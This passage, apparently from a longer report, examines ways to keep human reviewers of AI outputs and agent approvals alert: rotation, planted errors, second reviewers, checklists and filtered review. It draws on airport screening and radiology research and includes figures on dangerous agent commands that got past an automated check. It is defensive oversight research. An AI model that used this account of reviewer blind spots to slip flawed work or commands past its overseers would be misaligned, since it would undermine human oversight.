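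A ten-minute break is unlikely to undo much habituation. The people who saw the same security warnings on five consecutive days regained only about half of each day's lost attention overnight. A rater who has stopped noticing a verbal tic may need days away from it.

### Rotation

An organisation can move people between tasks or move flaw types between people. Moving people is simpler. An annotator might judge answers in the morning and write prompts in the afternoon, which rests their attention and gives them time away from the flaw. The airport trial is the closest to a controlled test of this, since officers in both groups took a break or moved to another post after screening. Doing so every 35 minutes instead of every 20 made no clear difference to their catch rate. There appear to be no controlled trials of rotation in moderation or annotation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving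 overseers between AI-assisted and unassisted work, but they haven't tested it.

To rotate flaw types, a team of four might give one person invented citations to check, another flattery, another verbal tics and another wrong dates, then swap every few weeks. Each person would see each flaw a quarter as often as a permanent specialist would. How much this helps depends on how quickly repeated exposure weakens people's reactions. At the rate in the app-store experiment, someone who refused 87% of risky apps at first would refuse 50% after 70 warnings but 81% after a quarter as many. In the experiment on misdeeds, by contrast, the first few repetitions caused most of the drop in condemnation. If the curve continued to 400 repetitions, the first 100 would account for more than three-quarters of the drop.

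Rotation is less certain to help if the team would otherwise share a mixed queue. Everyone would then see each flaw equally often in the long run either way, and rotation would only concentrate the exposure into certain weeks. Raters would both habituate and recover faster, and they may habituate again sooner with each new turn.

Rotation can also reduce expertise. Novices who had learned to sense abnormal mammograms at a glance retained little of the improvement a week later. People who scored classroom teaching drifted a great deal in their scoring during their first days, so a team that swaps every week might never settle on a steady standard. Short turns make more sense for verbal tics, which anyone can recognise, than for flattery about a business plan, which takes judgement to spot. A developer could test this by swapping flaw types among half of the team and then giving everyone the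 same hidden set of flawed and sound outputs.

### Planted errors

Airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a randomly chosen bag. An officer who spots it learns immediately that it was simulated. Since the airport knows which threats it added, it can calculate each officer's catch rate without knowing what passengers have packed. In the United States, officers whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

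Planted threats also make targets less rare, which alone may improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with short bursts of frequent targets. Participants searched 1,000 simulated luggage images without feedback, and only 2% of the images contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this search. In each burst, half the images contained a target and participants received feedback. Participants then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. However, they also raised more false alarms, so sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, and the bursts added 40% to the number of images.

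This was the only one of the team's seven experiments to raise the catch rate, as Peltier and Becker point out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017). In another experiment, people who were penalised for answering too quickly slowed down but caught no more targets, so a minimum time per answer may not help annotators either.

The benefit of a burst can continue after the burst ends. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with many threats only in the fourth. They did better on that set and on the fifth, where threats were rare again. Chen and Howe report that d′ also rose in this study and in a study of cervical cancer screening, but that the effects of a burst fade within a few dozen images.

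Planted targets work about as well scattered through a task as grouped in one block. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students caught more of these targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or spread through the task. False alarms stayed very rare. Becker and colleagues interpret this as a gain in sensitivity, but with so few false alarms, it is hard to rule out that the students became more willing to report a target.

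Planting one kind of target did not help people find another. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they caught more of the other Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the target planted most often but did not inspect more items overall. A developer who plants only invented citations may therefore help raters find invented citations but not other kinds of flaws.

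Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every item makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, so a project should probably give feedback only on planted errors. Planted errors work best for rare flaws. If 2% of outputs are flawed, raising the share to 20% takes 225 planted errors for every 1,000 real outputs. If 21% are already flawed, rarity is unlikely to be the main problem, and planting more of the same flaw gives raters more chances to get used to it. Planted errors can still measure the catch rate, as calibration items do. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a planted error should trigger a break, rotation or retraining, but warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

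Planted errors can do harm if they affect real decisions. At the airport, staff rescreened every bag whose image had contained a simulated threat, in case the officer had overlooked a real one beside it. Similarly, after a rater in an AI project has judged an altered output, the software should restore the original and send it for review. When an agent is waiting for approval, only the text on the screen should change, as in Anthropic's experiment, so that nothing runs if the user approves a planted command. The user must then see the real command before the agent continues.

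To protect the training data, a project can tag planted items with hidden identifiers, then remove those items before training the reward model or calculating the AI's error rate. It must remove every comparison that includes a planted answer. If an annotator ranked that answer against eight others, the project must delete eight pairs. Even then, labels collected with and without planted errors are not strictly comparable, because planting can make annotators more likely to flag real outputs.

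### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws that the first one missed. If each misses 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same flaws, both miss 30% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%.

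Shared exposure can produce such a correlation. Suppose half of the flaws are invented citations and half are flattery. Each reviewer misses 50% of the kind they are used to and 10% of the other kind, or 30% of all flaws. If both are used to invented citations, both miss 25% of those and 1% of the flattery, or 13% of all flaws. If one is used to invented citations and the other to flattery, both miss 5% of all flaws. A team that rotates flaw types could deliberately pair reviewers who are used to different kinds.

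Two reviewers can also miss the same flaw because it is hard to see. Researchers can study this by showing someone the same image twice. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* explains that the chance of missing a target twice through bad luck is the square of the chance of missing it once, whereas a target that is hard to find will probably be missed both times. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues found in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (2024) that most misses in such searches are due to luck. A second look should catch many of these chance misses, but it won't catch a plausible invented citation if neither reviewer looks it up.

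Trials of double review have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding a second searcher reduced the extra misses caused by targets being rare, and another in which it didn't. In the second experiment, according to Chen and Howe, both searchers tended to miss the same targets. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, describe a 52-year-old woman whose first reader did not report a faint area near the edge of her mammogram. The second reader reported it, and a biopsy found cancer. This case was chosen for teaching, so it can't show how often a second reader catches what the first missed.

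Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets would be a better use of the second person's time. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, but planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When blurred discs stood in for tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms and left d′ about the same. The study had only seven pairs of searchers, so it could have missed a moderate gain. Planting may also take more time than it seems to. In a similar experiment with letters, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was empty in the planted-target arrangement and 13.5 seconds in the two-person arrangement.

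The benefit of a second reviewer also depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table assumes each reviewer independently misses 30% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs.

| Rule | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Either of two can flag the output | 9% | 19% |
| Both must flag it | 51% | 1% |
| A third settles disagreements | 21.6% | 2.8% |

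Using a third reviewer removes most of the false alarms but also more than half of the second reviewer's benefit. In practice the third reviewer may do better, because they know the output is in dispute and can investigate it. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. Chotai and colleagues warn that earlier reports can fix a radiologist on the wrong conclusion.

Software can also act as a second reviewer. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check let through 116, of which the human testers refused six. Together they would have let through 110, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the check alone. If their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got through, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than chance predicts. The testers added little because they refused few of the commands.

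### Checklists and fewer reviews

Checklists are meant to stop people from overlooking a second flaw after finding the first. Chotai and colleagues advise radiologists to survey the whole image before concentrating on an obvious abnormality and to search again afterwards, using a standard template. Their advice is based on expert opinion rather than a trial. A similar checklist for AI answers would have separate items for citations, other facts, flattery and style.

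Ticking a box marked "citations checked" can become as automatic as approving a prompt. Asking for a link to each article would make it harder to tick the box without checking, but each answer would take longer. The order of the questions can matter too, since annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive when they checked for offensive language second. Varying the order between annotators would spread this effect across flaw types.

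Tools that show people what they have already checked can make them miss more. Peltier and Becker tracked people's eyes as they looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures. When each part of the picture brightened as they looked at it, they found him 75.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% without the brightening. But when parts dimmed after they had looked, they found him 53.4% of the time, compared with 65.9% without the dimming. People returned to dimmed parts less often, so they had fewer chances to correct a miss. Neither method improved accuracy in a search for letters. A labelling tool that greys out paragraphs a rater has read could likewise discourage the rater from rereading them and catching missed flaws.

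Having people review only suspicious outputs saves effort and makes flaws less rare among the outputs they see. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and a filter selects 100, including 16 of the flawed ones. At roughly the miss rates of the 2005 baggage experiment (30% for very rare targets and 16% for less rare ones), a reviewer would catch 14 flaws by reading all 1,000 and 13 by reading only the selected 100.

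The other four flaws would get no review, nor would any new kind of flaw the filter failed to recognise. Reviewing a small random sample of the unselected outputs would help reveal these gaps. With filtering, reviewers also see recurring flaws more often per hour, which reduces the problem of rarity but could speed up habituation.

The table matches the remedies to their intended mechanisms. It counts people who approve agents' actions as AI raters.

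| Remedy | Mechanism it should act on | Evidence | Tested on AI raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and session limits | Tiredness and, after longer breaks, habituation | No clear loss of catches in longer airport sessions | No known trial |
| Moving people between tasks | Tiredness and habituation | Less frequent changes did no clear harm at the airport | No known trial |
| Moving flaw types between people | Habituation and shared blind spots | Indirect only | No known trial |
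| Changing the look of prompts | Habituation to the prompt, and habit | Slower decline in refusals of risky apps | No known trial |
| Planted errors with feedback | Rarity | More catches in laboratory searches, but only for the kinds planted | Used to measure catch rates, not tested as a remedy |
| Second reviewer | Chance misses, and habituation if the two have seen different flaws | Mixed | Software compared with people, but not pairs of people |
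| Checklist by flaw type | Stopping after a first find | Expert advice | Separate boxes used, but their effect on misses not tested |
| Fewer, better-chosen reviews | Tiredness and rarity | Catches fell over time when airport officers worked fast | One small experiment, which found no improvement |
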